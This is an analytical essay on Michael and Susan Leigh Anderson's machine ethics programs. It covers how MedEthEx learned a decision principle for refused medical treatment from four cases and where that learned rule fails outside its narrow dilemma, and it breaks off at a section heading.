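# From a limited domain to general machine ethics: what the Andersons' demonstration shows and does not show

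## Machine ethics and the claim of 2007

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take ethical considerations into account in their decisions. The field took shape in the mid-2000s, on the border between philosophy and artificial intelligence, and the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson did much to establish it. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) reported that a machine can learn an ethical principle from examples of correct ethical judgments and then use the principle to guide its behaviour, "at least in a limited domain".

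The domain was very limited. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons considered three duties, and their program used a few cases with known answers to learn a rule for choosing between the two options. They then built the rule into two prototypes. MedEthEx advises a health worker who faces the dilemma. EthEl, meant for the care of the elderly, decides when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to notify an overseer that the patient has refused. A limited domain, in this sense, is a set of situations for which somebody has fixed the options, relevant duties and range of cases in advance.

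One program and one dilemma are enough to support the claim as the Andersons worded it, because a single working example proves that a thing can be done. Without its qualification, the claim would cover every moral question a machine might meet, and one program and one dilemma would be thin evidence for that. Yet the Andersons plainly aimed for more than a limited domain. They said the field's ultimate goal was a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle or set of principles, and they valued principles partly because a machine could use them to find the right action in new situations and even in new domains.

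Machine ethics concerns how machines should behave, such as whether a reminder device should report a patient who won't take a pill. The older subject of computer ethics deals with how people use machines, including whether a hospital may sell its patients' records. The Andersons took up machine ethics partly because self-driving cars and armed robots can hurt people, and the public may refuse to live with autonomous machines whose conduct it cannot trust. They also hoped to improve ethics itself, since a programmer has to remove the vagueness from a theory before a machine can run it. They liked to cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest".

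### Four kinds of ethical agent

The Andersons took their vocabulary from the philosopher James Moor, who in 2006 distinguished four senses in which a machine can be "ethical". Moor later explained the scheme for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, checks that the customer has the money, pays out the correct amount and often limits the day's withdrawals, but it has no representation of honesty or theft. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles, uses them to work out what to do, and can resolve conflicts between them reasonably. No everyday example existed,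 so Moor used the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments like an explicit one, and it also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). The standard example is a normal adult human.

The scheme has lasted: Czyszczoń (2025) asked whether it still has value for regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

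The Andersons, like Moor, aimed at an explicit ethical agent. Moor thought full agents were too ambitious a target for the present and implicit agents not ambitious enough. The Andersons wanted a machine that could justify its actions. A machine with an explicit principle can cite it when someone asks why an action was right, and people who doubt the machine can inspect the principle. If a designer only programs good behaviour for foreseen situations, the machine also has no guidance in unforeseen ones.

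Critics draw what Moor calls a bright line in front of full ethical agents. Some hold that only a full ethical agent counts as an ethical agent, others that no machine could become a full one. Moor replies that a chess program has neither consciousness nor free will, yet plays well because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well. He sees no reason why ethics must be different. The Andersons argue that critics conflate doing the right action, and being able to justify it, with being morally responsible for it. Responsibility may well require intention and free will, but they argue that doing the right thing and citing an acceptable principle for it does not. They also argue that a machine might learn to take suffering into account without feeling anything, and that people often judge badly when they feel strong emotion.

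Anyone who thinks moral judgment is necessarily a conscious activity will not accept this, and will think the chess comparison begs the question. But people can examine whether a machine's verdicts are right and its reasons are good without first settling what the machine is.

A condition in Moor's definition causes more trouble for the claim of 2007. The Andersons say that EthEl minimally satisfies the definition of an explicit ethical agent, in a constrained domain, because it calculates the best action from a principle. Moor, however, describes explicit agents as dealing with a variety of situations, using general principles that they adjust or interpret to fit. He added in an earlier version of the article, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only one of degree. A program with one rule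 for one dilemma ranks low on that scale because it handles very little variety, although it does represent its principle, which the cash machine does not.

### Duties that can give way

Before a machine can follow ethical principles, its builders must choose some. The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen began with the theory that seemed easiest to compute, Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program named Jeremy that applies this theory. For each person affected by an action, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be, on a scale from +2 to –2, and how likely it is, with values of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person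 and adds the products. Suppose one action is very likely to please one person very much, and another is somewhat likely to please three people somewhat. The first scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the second 3 × (1 × 0.5) = 1.5, so the first is the right action according to the theory.

The Andersons objected to Jeremy's utilitarian theory, not its arithmetic. They wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, cover every dilemma, be practicable and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Utilitarianism can meet the first three requirements, but most ethicists believe it fails the last because it can permit killing one person to save five.

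So the Andersons turned to the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. A utilitarian would say he should break it because doing so produces more good. Ross agrees that he should, but because his duty to relieve distress is more pressing in these circumstances than his duty to keep promises. To show that the explanations differ, he supposes that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. A utilitarian would have to break the promise. Ross thinks hardly anyone would agree, since it takes a much larger gain than that to justify breaking a promise.

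He called such duties prima facie duties. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. Ross apologised for the phrase, which suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant something real in the situation that continues to count even when it loses. A person who rightly breaks a promise still owes the other party some amends. His list, which he did not claim was complete, has seven entries:

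- fidelity (keeping promises, and not lying)
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for services received
- justice, in the sense of happiness distributed according to merit
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

Philosophers have since disputed the number of duties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives a reading in which only five are basic.

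A list of duties does not settle what to do when the duties conflict. Anderson and Anderson give an example in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. You have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, and as you leave, a friend rings to say that her car has broken down and that you owe her a favour. Fidelity supports keeping the promise, gratitude supports helping your friend, and beneficence supports both. Ross offered some rough guidance (not harming is in general more binding than helping, and promises weigh heavily), but beyond that he could see no general rules for comparing the strength of duties. He quoted Aristotle's line "The decision rests with perception" and compared weighing duties to judging a poem, where nobody deduces the merit of the whole from a tally of its beauties and defects.

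The Andersons saw this as the defect to repair. A machine has no such perception, and people who rely on theirs tend to judge the convenient duty the weightiest. They wanted a decision principle, a rule that settles which of two options is ethically preferable when duties conflict. This goes strongly against Ross, who left out such a rule deliberately because he doubted that a general one existed. A rule for three duties in one kind of medical case is compatible with that doubt, since duties might trade off in a regular way there but not across life as a whole. Anyone proposing a rule meant to hold everywhere would have to overcome that doubt.

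For the medical case, the Andersons used a shorter list of duties, the four principles from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Respect for autonomy means not interfering with a patient's effective exercise of choice, nonmaleficence means not harming the patient, beneficence means promoting the patient's welfare, and justice means distributing the benefits and burdens of health care fairly. A refusal of treatment is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the medical situation and the likely results of going without treatment, and is sufficiently free of both outside pressures, such as other people's insistence or a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. The case of refused treatment involves every principle except justice, which the Andersons left aside.

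These principles inherit the gap in Ross's theory. *Medical ethics*, a BMJ article that recommends the approach to doctors, describes them as prima facie commitments that help with decisions but do not supply ordered rules.

The Andersons took their way of filling the gap from John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed that philosophers look for moral principles somewhat as scientists look for laws, using judgments about particular cases as evidence. The judgments should come from reasonable, informed people who can imagine the interests of others, have nothing to gain or lose by the verdict, feel sure of it, and agree with other such people about similar cases. These people must also reach their verdicts without consciously applying a principle, since otherwise the principle would be tested against itself. Philosophers then look for a set of principles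 that would yield the same verdicts when applied intelligently to the same cases. Rawls required a precise statement of the judgments that the principles were meant to cover, and he too asked only for a procedure strong enough to decide some conflicts.

Philosophers now call the developed form of this method reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of relevant argument and theory. This can mean revising a principle to fit a firm judgment about a case, or revising a judgment to fit a well-supported principle. Anderson and colleagues adopted mainly the first kind of revision. They generalised from cases on which ethicists agreed, tested the resulting rule on further cases, and planned to refine it wherever it departed from the ethicists' intuitions, but they left the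 ethicists' verdicts unchanged. A rule obtained this way can make expert opinion explicit and consistent, but it gives no independent check on whether the experts are right.

### Why medicine, and why an adviser

Medicine suited the project partly for practical reasons. It involved four duties instead of Ross's seven, and Susan Anderson already worked in biomedical ethics. Health workers would usually have the facts needed to judge whether a duty was at stake and how seriously. An ageing population and new treatments were also creating dilemmas that people wanted help with.

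Above all, ethicists agree more about medical cases than about cases in other fields, and the program needed agreed answers to learn from. The Andersons suggest two reasons for this agreement. First, doctors, insurers and hospital boards needed decisions, so bioethicists spent a good deal of time arguing over actual cases. Second, medicine has a goal that is ethically defensible in itself, the patient's health, whereas a business may aim to make as much money as possible and a lawyer may serve a client who deserves to lose. In those fields, ethics only limits how the goal is pursued.

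Starting with an ethical adviser, which recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person, also simplified the task. An adviser can serve a select group of users in a small number of circumstances. It can ask those users for the facts, which avoids the hard problem of having a machine find them itself. The public will probably accept a machine that advises sooner than one that acts. Where experts disagree, an adviser can hand the decision back to the user.

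These choices make sense in a first experiment, but they also mean that the Andersons had reduced or removed, before they began, most of the difficulties that a machine with a wider remit would face, including finding the facts, choosing the relevant duties and coping with disagreement. They justified this order by arguing that if nobody can make ethics computable even to the extent that experts agree, nobody can build a machine that behaves ethically. A failure in medicine would therefore have counted heavily against the whole enterprise, but success counts for less because it meets a necessary condition where that condition was easiest to meet.

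The remaining questions are what the demonstration established about refused treatments and closely similar problems, and whether it gives any reason to expect a general ethical machine. A general ethical machine here means a single machine, conscious or not, that reaches defensible moral verdicts in open-ended settings, where nobody has fixed the options, the relevant considerations or the kinds of case in advance.

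## How the Andersons' program learned a rule from four cases

When the Andersons began, most people regarded machine ethics as science fiction. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalled that the project kept to immediate, practical problems in order to give evidence that ethics "is representable and computable".

MedEthEx handles only the dilemma of refused treatment, in which the health worker can accept the refusal or try again, but can't force the treatment on the patient. The choice is difficult because the health worker shouldn't press the patient needlessly, yet may have good reason to worry about why the patient refused. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) presented the program as a prototype that would apply what it learned to new cases as well as similar ones.

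### Turning a case into numbers

During training, an ethicist describes the two options in each patient's case, gives a numerical estimate of how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, and says which option is right. The estimates run from +2 for maximal satisfaction to −2 for a serious violation, with 0 where an option neither satisfies nor violates the duty. As in Jeremy, the Andersons' earlier utilitarian program, the strength of an effect matters. Anderson and colleagues combined its intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single number.

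For nonmaleficence, −2 means that the option will probably lead to severe harm that the health worker could have prevented, and −1 that it will probably lead to some preventable harm. A score of +1 means that the option will probably prevent some harm, and +2 that it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence concerns the patient's quality of life. A score of −2 means that the other option would probably have improved the patient's life significantly, and −1 that it would probably have improved it somewhat. Positive scores mean that the option being scored will probably improve the patient's life to the same degrees.

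Autonomy takes only three of the five values. Trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if the health worker believes it isn't. A score of −2 would mean forced treatment and 0 would mean autonomy was not at stake, neither of which can occur in this dilemma.

These definitions broaden nonmaleficence a little. The principle forbids harming the patient, but here a health worker who accepts a refusal and does nothing more can score −2 because the untreated illness will harm the patient. Trying again also gets credit for the full effect of the treatment, as though persuasion were sure to work.

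In the training cases, the two options have opposite scores for harm and benefit. If trying again scores +2 for preventing severe harm, accepting the refusal scores −2 for allowing it. Three facts therefore determine all the scores: how much harm is at stake (none, some or severe), how much benefit is at stake (none, some or significant), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, the number the Andersons report.

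### Four patients

The program learned from four of the 18.

One patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid him to take medicine. The health worker should accept his refusal because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

Another patient has a virus that must run its course, and medication could only relieve some of the symptoms. He refuses it because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. A decision that rests on false information is not fully autonomous, but the medication would do so little good that the doctor should accept the refusal anyway.

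The next patient has incurable cancer, and more chemotherapy would give him a few extra months, relatively free of pain. He refuses it because he has convinced himself, despite clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again to change his mind, since the refusal is not fully autonomous, he will die sooner without treatment, and he may come to regret losing the chance to live longer.

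The last patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. It has brought him repeated rejection and damaged his career and social life, but he refuses simple, safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. The doctor is convinced that the refusal stems from depression and that surgery could transform his life. The doctor should try again.

The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the duty differences, or how much better the right option satisfies each duty than the wrong one. A negative difference means the wrong option does better on that duty.

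| Patient | Right answer | Accept | Try again | Duty differences (right option minus wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, religious refusal | Accept | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | −4, −4, 3 |
| Virus, false rumour | Accept | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, 2 |
| Cancer, denial | Try again | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | 2, 2, −2 |
| Facial growth, depression | Try again | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | 0, 4, −2 |

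Some of these scores are debatable. The growth has plainly hurt the last patient, yet nonmaleficence scores 0 and his whole loss is counted under beneficence. But the cancer patient's earlier death counts under both duties.

### From examples to clauses

The Andersons used inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that finds logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Law (2018) describes the goal as finding a hypothesis that explains the examples, given existing background knowledge. In MedEthEx, the hypothesis defines a relation named *supersedes*, which holds between two options when the first is ethically preferable to the second.

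Each of the four patients' cases provides both a positive and a negative example. If accepting is preferable to trying again, then trying again is not preferable to accepting, so swapping the options reverses the sign of every difference and gives the negative example. The infection case (−4, −4, 3) becomes (4, 4, −3), and the virus, cancer and facial growth cases become (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2).

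The rule consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for each of the three duty differences. An option supersedes its rival if it meets all three minimums of at least one clause. No difference can be lower than −4, so a minimum of −4 has no effect. The program starts from the most general rule possible, under which every option supersedes every other. That rule covers the negative examples as well as the positive ones, so the program adds clauses and raises minimums until the rule covers all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

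This can be retraced by hand for the cancer patient, whose differences are (2, 2, −2). A clause with minimums of (−4, −4, −4) covers every case, including his. To exclude the negative example (4, 4, −3) but still cover him, a minimum must rise above the example's value on a duty where his value is higher. Autonomy is the only such duty, so its minimum rises to −2. The negative example (0, 2, −2) matches him on beneficence and autonomy, so only nonmaleficence can separate the two, and its minimum rises to 1. That also excludes the remaining negative examples, whose nonmaleficence differences are −2 and 0. The finished clause has minimums of (1, −4, −2), with beneficence still at its starting value.

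The same procedure gives the other three clauses. The names in the table are only labels for what each clause does.

| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | Training case behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | −4 | −4 | 3 | Infection |
| Little at stake | −1 | −3 | −1 | Virus |
| Harm | 1 | −4 | −2 | Cancer |
| Large benefit | −4 | 3 | −2 | Facial growth |

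Besides their own training cases, the full-autonomy clause covers eight of the 14 cases that the program was not trained on, the little-at-stake clause covers one and the harm clause covers the other five. The large-benefit clause is needed only for the man with the facial growth, because every other case it covers is also covered by the harm clause.

Every minimum above −4 is exactly one point above a value in some negative example, which means the program left each clause as loose as the examples allowed. Anderson and colleagues defend this as a working assumption. If a region of possible cases contains no known negative example, the program treats every case in it as positive until a negative one turns up, and then tightens the clause. They see this as in the spirit of reflective equilibrium, in which a principle drawn from cases stays open to revision by further cases.

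The full-autonomy clause hardly needs the assumption. Its minimums are the differences in the infection case, so the verdict in every other case it covers follows by dominance: if an option wins in one case, an option that does at least as well on every duty wins too. If a health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, they should also accept one that will harm the patient less.

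The harm clause is more speculative. The cancer patient stood to suffer some harm and lose some benefit, but the clause also covers patients who would suffer some harm and lose no benefit, a combination that no training case settled. The Andersons acknowledge that other sets of clauses would cover the positive cases equally well. Their program left beneficence out of the harm clause because it was biased toward restricting as few duties as possible.

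### Two patients and one point

To decide a new case, the program subtracts one option's scores from the other's and checks the result against the clauses, using a standard method of automatic theorem proving. Anderson and Anderson's example is another patient, who refuses an antibiotic because his religious beliefs forbid medication. The antibiotic would probably prevent complications from his illness, but they are unlikely to be severe, and he understands what his refusal may lead to. In the order used above, accepting his refusal scores (−1, −1, +2) and trying again to change his mind scores (+1, +1, −1).

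The duty differences in favour of accepting are therefore (−2, −2, 3). They meet the full-autonomy clause, whose minimums are (−4, −4, 3), so accepting supersedes trying again. The differences in favour of trying again are (2, 2, −3), which meet no clause because −3 for autonomy is below the minimum in every one. The program recommends accepting the refusal, and the Andersons say medical ethicists would agree.

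If this patient has no religious objection and instead refuses because of a false rumour about the antibiotic, accepting his refusal drops from +2 to +1 on autonomy, and the differences in its favour become (−2, −2, 2). That misses the full-autonomy clause by one point on autonomy and the little-at-stake clause by one point on nonmaleficence, and it misses the other two by more. Trying again now has differences of (2, 2, −2), which meet the harm clause, so a change of one point on one duty has reversed the advice. The cancer patient's case has the same numbers, so the program treats a man who might suffer mild complications and a man who is dying of cancer as the same case.

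### The rule in words

The learned decision principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal that is not fully autonomous if there is any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The harm and large-benefit clauses identify those cases, and the full-autonomy and little-at-stake clauses require accepting the refusal in all the others. Under this rule, the health worker should accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 possible cases and challenge it in the other seven.

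The Andersons report that after training on four cases, the program answered the other 14 correctly. How much this proves depends on how different the 14 are from the four. They also believe that nobody had stated the principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists said about particular patients. If they are right, this is a modest but real discovery. A doctor can read the rule, remember it and disagree with it, none of which is possible with a set of scattered verdicts.

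The Andersons add that the rule supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. Under the rule, some harm is enough to justify challenging a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, but some loss of benefit is not. Among the four training cases, the virus patient shows that a small loss of benefit is not enough, but no case shows that a small harm is enough by itself. The program added the second point by leaving beneficence out of the harm clause, and the verdicts the Andersons took from ethicists agreed with it. The rule supports Ross only loosely, because he contrasted injuring people with benefiting them, whereas most of the "harm" in these cases comes from an illness that the health worker fails to treat. The rule therefore compares failing to prevent harm with failing to make a life better.

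The correct answers came from the project's ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflected a general consensus, and from ten pages of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989). Although the book is mainly about decisions on behalf of patients who are not competent to decide for themselves, it also analyzes competence in detail, and the reasons for doubting a patient's competence overlap with the reasons for doubting that a refusal is fully autonomous.

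The match is imperfect, though, because Buchanan and Brock are known for a sliding scale of competence, on which a riskier decision calls for a higher standard. MedEthEx assumes that the patient is competent, and the level of risk does not affect whether a refusal counts as fully autonomous. Even so, the Andersons believed that the answers they used were generally accepted among bioethicists.

### Why rules and not weights

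Anderson and colleagues rejected the more obvious way to combine duties, which is to weight them, because they thought weights could not express the relationships between the duties. With weights, a designer would multiply each score by the weight assigned to its duty, add up the results and choose the option with the higher total.

The four training cases bear them out. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. If the right option is to come out ahead each time, the weights must satisfy four conditions:

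- infection: −4*n* − 4*b* + 3*a* > 0
- virus: −2*b* + 2*a* > 0
- cancer: 2*n* + 2*b* − 2*a* > 0
- facial growth: 4*b* − 2*a* > 0

The infection case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*n* + *b*), and the cancer case requires *n* + *b* to be greater than *a*. Together they require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, so *a* must be negative. But the virus case requires *a* to be greater than *b*, and the facial growth case requires 2*b* to be greater than *a*. Together these require 2*a* to be greater than *a*, so *a* must be positive. No set of weights can therefore satisfy all four conditions. The clauses can fit all four cases because they can treat full autonomy as a veto that no amount of harm or benefit overrides.

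However, weights fail partly because of the Andersons' scoring scale. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal gains only one point, which in the infection case has to outweigh the patient's death. If accepting such a refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 5 for nonmaleficence, 3 for beneficence and 4 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases.

They had other reasons for choosing logic. Nobody knew in advance how the duties were related, or even whether the relationships were transitive, meaning that if one set of considerations outweighed a second and the second outweighed a third, the first would outweigh the third. A logical language leaves such questions open and makes it easy to add common-sense knowledge about duties and revise it later. People can also inspect the rule it produces. In the 2021 interview, Anderson and colleagues made the same point against deep learning,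 where systems emerge "in a black-box fashion" from data that nobody has vetted. Michael Anderson doubted that anyone could guarantee that such systems would behave ethically, and thought people would be unlikely to accept them without a guarantee.

Another attraction of logical clauses was that a computer can check them for consistency. The learned clauses are consistent across the 18 cases, since they never make each option preferable to the other. They would be inconsistent if both options had identical scores, because differences of (0, 0, 0) meet the little-at-stake clause in both directions, and each option would supersede the other. This cannot happen in the dilemma of refused treatment, where accepting always scores better on autonomy than trying again, but it shows how closely the clauses fit the dilemma they came from. When the interviewers asked about conflicts between equally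 strong duties, Michael Anderson replied that a machine could choose either option once its time ran out.

### What the adviser asks

MedEthEx asks health workers questions and works out the three duty scores from their answers, because health workers do not describe their patients in numbers. For each duty, the Andersons built a finite-state automaton, which here works much like a flow chart. Each answer leads to another question, a score for that duty, or a request for more information. The Andersons used ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma to design these charts, because a user without that knowledge could easily misjudge how seriously an option violates a duty.

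For nonmaleficence and beneficence, the health worker has to say what the treatment would prevent or improve, and by how much. Autonomy requires more questions, because the health worker has to judge both the patient's understanding and freedom from external and internal pressures. The internal pressures include pain, fear, the effects of medication, and values the patient is likely to abandon later. The program then applies the clauses, recommends an option and justifies it.

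Those answers require a good deal of ethical judgment. The man with the facial growth has said that being an outcast is his lot in life, and somebody has to decide whether this is depression or a considered view. The program will advise the doctor to try again if the doctor thinks the man is depressed, or to accept his choice if the doctor thinks it is settled, and it will have applied its rule correctly in either case.

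## What was held fixed, and what happens when it varies

MedEthEx answered correctly in all 14 cases it had not learned from. How much that says about a machine with a wider remit depends on what made the result possible, and the Andersons settled much of that before the program ran. They fixed six things:

- **The dilemma.** Every case concerns a competent adult who has refused a recommended treatment.
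- **The options.** The health worker accepts the refusal or tries again. Offering a different treatment or asking a colleague to talk to the patient is not on the list.
- **The duties.** Three duties count. A promise the doctor made, the cost of the treatment and the needs of the patient's children cannot affect the answer.
- **The scores.** People judge how much harm is at stake and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The program receives only the results.
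- **The answers.** The Andersons took ethicists to agree about all 18 cases.
- **The direction of harm and benefit.** Trying again never scores worse than accepting on either nonmaleficence or beneficence, so autonomy is the only duty that can favour accepting.

The restriction on harm and benefit is the easiest to overlook. Patients often refuse treatment because of its side effects. The Andersons' cancer patient would have had his extra months relatively free of pain, but many patients offered chemotherapy expect the opposite. Once side effects matter, preventing harm may favour one option while improving the patient's life favours the other. This never happens in the 18 cases, so the rule is needed only to settle whether autonomy outweighs the other two duties.

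In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson acknowledged several of these limits. They had considered only certain types of dilemma, assumed a particular set of duties and used a narrow range of scores, and they planned to lift all three restrictions. They also explained that if two cases had the same scores but ethicists recommended different actions, the machine's teachers would know that it needed either another duty, to capture a relevant difference between the cases, or a scale with more steps.

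MedEthEx already includes two cases that have identical scores but might call for different answers: the cancer patient and the man who believes a rumour about his antibiotic. If ethicists would press the cancer patient to reconsider but leave the other man alone, no rule based on those scores could match their judgments. The problem would show only if somebody put both cases to the ethicists, because a program given only one of them could not detect that its scores leave something out.

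### How many of the 14 answers were new

Of the 18 combinations of harm, benefit and autonomy, nine involve a fully autonomous refusal, which the health worker should always accept. The infection patient's case is the hardest of these nine, so the answers to the other eight follow from it by dominance.

The table shows the other nine cases, in which the refusal is not fully autonomous.

| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
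|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | Accept (follows from the virus patient) | Accept (virus patient) | Try again (facial growth patient) |
| **Some harm** | Try again (does not follow) | Try again (cancer patient) | Try again (follows from the cancer patient) |
| **Severe harm** | Try again (does not follow) | Try again (follows from the cancer patient) | Try again (follows from the cancer patient) |

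Dominance therefore settles 12 of the 14 untrained cases (8 + 1 + 3). The Andersons do not give this count, but it follows from their published scores. The two exceptions have duty differences of (2, 0, −2) and (4, 0, −2) in favour of trying again. They might describe a patient who believes a false rumour and refuses a vaccine that would prevent a mild illness (the first case) or a severe one (the second) but would not otherwise improve his life. The two cases are not independent, because if the health worker should try again when the illness is mild, dominance gives the same answer when it is severe. So the program had to go beyond dominance only for the mild illness, and its answer there matched the ethicists'.

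The form of the rule guaranteed the 12 answers. Each clause only sets minimums, so a clause that covers one case also covers any case whose differences are equal or higher. Any rule of this form that fits the four training cases and excludes their opposites must get those 12 right. A program that gave the wrong answer for both vaccine patients would still have scored 12 out of 14.

The choice of training cases mattered too. There are 3,060 ways to pick four cases out of 18, and only one of those sets settles the other 14 cases by dominance. It contains the infection patient, the virus patient, the facial growth patient and the patient who refuses a vaccine against a mild illness. The Andersons used the same set, except with the cancer patient instead of the vaccine patient. Four fully autonomous refusals would have given the program no example in which a health worker should try again.

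The learned rule could still be right, and teaching it with a few cases that mark the boundary between accepting and persisting is sensible, because a doctor wants to know where that boundary is. But the evidence that the program can extend what it has learned to unfamiliar cases consists of one modest extension, so it is weaker than a score of 14 correct answers out of 14 suggests.

### The rule outside its 18 cases

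Each of the three duty differences can take nine values, from −4 to 4, so Anderson and colleagues defined their rule over a space of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 points. Swapping the two options reverses the sign of each difference, so the 729 points represent 365 comparisons, made up of 364 pairs of opposite points and one point where the options have identical scores. The dilemma of refused treatment uses 18 of the 365. Applying the published clauses to the other 347 is a fair way to see how much of the rule depends on the dilemma it came from.

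Suppose a health worker can see a patient in the morning or the afternoon, and the only difference is that the morning appointment would do the patient slightly more good. The differences in favour of the morning are (0, 1, 0). They meet the little-at-stake clause, whose minimums are (−1, −3, −1), so the morning appointment supersedes the afternoon one. The differences in favour of the afternoon are (0, −1, 0), which also meet the clause, so each appointment is ethically preferable to the other.

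The same thing happens when avoiding harm conflicts with providing benefit. A depressed patient, for example, might want an operation that would transform his life but also severely harm him. The health worker can go along with his wish or try to talk him out of it. Trying to talk him out of it scores four points better on nonmaleficence, four worse on beneficence and two worse on autonomy. These differences, (4, −4, −2), meet the harm clause. The differences in favour of going along, (−4, 4, 2), meet the large-benefit clause, so each option again supersedes the other.

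Double verdicts of this kind occur in 76 of the 365 comparisons, or about one in five. In one, the options have identical scores. In 60, the duties conflict, as they do over the operation. In the remaining 15, one option is at least as good as the other on every duty and better on at least one. In the most lopsided of these, with differences of (1, 3, 1), the better option scores higher on all three duties, by three points on beneficence, yet the other option also counts as preferable.

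A more charitable reading takes *supersedes* to mean "is at least as good as", so two options that supersede each other are tied. This fits the operation fairly well, since severe harm and a transformed life are both at stake, the patient's judgment is in doubt, and ethicists might well disagree. It would be sensible for an adviser to report a tie and hand the decision back.

A tie is still the wrong answer about the appointments. The morning would do the patient more good and nothing favours the afternoon, so a health worker would have no reason to choose the afternoon. The judgment that the morning is better is also closely related to dominance, which accounts for 12 of the 14 correct answers within the dilemma. It would be odd to rely on that kind of inference there and give it up when the options are appointments.

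Adding a third option causes different trouble. Return to the infection patient, who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. Accepting his refusal scores (−2, −2, +2) and trying again scores (+2, +2, −1). Now let the health worker offer close nursing without medicine, which his religion permits, and suppose that an ethicist scores this compromise 0 for harm, 0 for benefit and +1 for autonomy. The published clauses then give three verdicts:

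- Accepting beats trying again, with differences of (−4, −4, 3).
- Trying again beats the compromise, with differences of (2, 2, −2).
- The compromise beats accepting, with differences of (2, 2, −1).

The pairwise verdicts form a cycle, with no ties. Anderson and colleagues designed the program to look for an action that supersedes all the others, and here there isn't one. They had left open whether the relationships between duties were transitive, a question that cannot arise with only two options. With three, the learned rule is not transitive, so the health worker gets no advice about a patient who may die.

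### Refining the rule case by case

Anderson and colleagues answered this objection before anyone had raised it. They called some of the space their clauses cover "somewhat speculative" and proposed to develop further cases, refining the rule wherever it classified one wrongly.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the four clauses as a finished theory. The double verdict about the appointments is the sort of mistake the method should correct. Suppose an ethicist gives the program the morning appointment, (0, 1, 0), as a new positive example. Its opposite, (0, −1, 0), becomes a negative example. The little-at-stake clause must now exclude that example and still cover the virus patient, whose differences are (0, −2, 2). Only autonomy separates the two, so the clause's minimum for autonomy rises from −1 to 1.

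That removes the mistake, but the tightened clause no longer covers the morning appointment, so the program needs a fifth clause. If the program restricts as few duties as possible, as it did before, the new clause has minimums of (−4, 0, −1). The program now recommends only the morning appointment. However, the fifth clause also covers (−4, 0, 0), an option that does far worse on harm and no better on anything. That option lost to its harmless rival under the original four clauses, but the two tie after the correction.

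Another example would reveal the new mistake, and the program could correct that too, so the reply succeeds as a defence of the method. But it does not help someone who wants to use the rule today on an untried problem, because the program treats untried cases as safe, and each correction can add more of them. Somebody has to find the bad cases, recognise the mistakes and feed them back to the program.

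The Andersons could fix some of these problems more quickly by adding by hand the rule that an option which is better on one duty and no worse on the others always wins, and that its rival never does. This would settle all 15 lopsided comparisons. It would not resolve the circle of three options, since each of them is better than each of the others in some respect. The improvement would also come from the program's designers rather than its examples.

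### From refused treatments to missed pills

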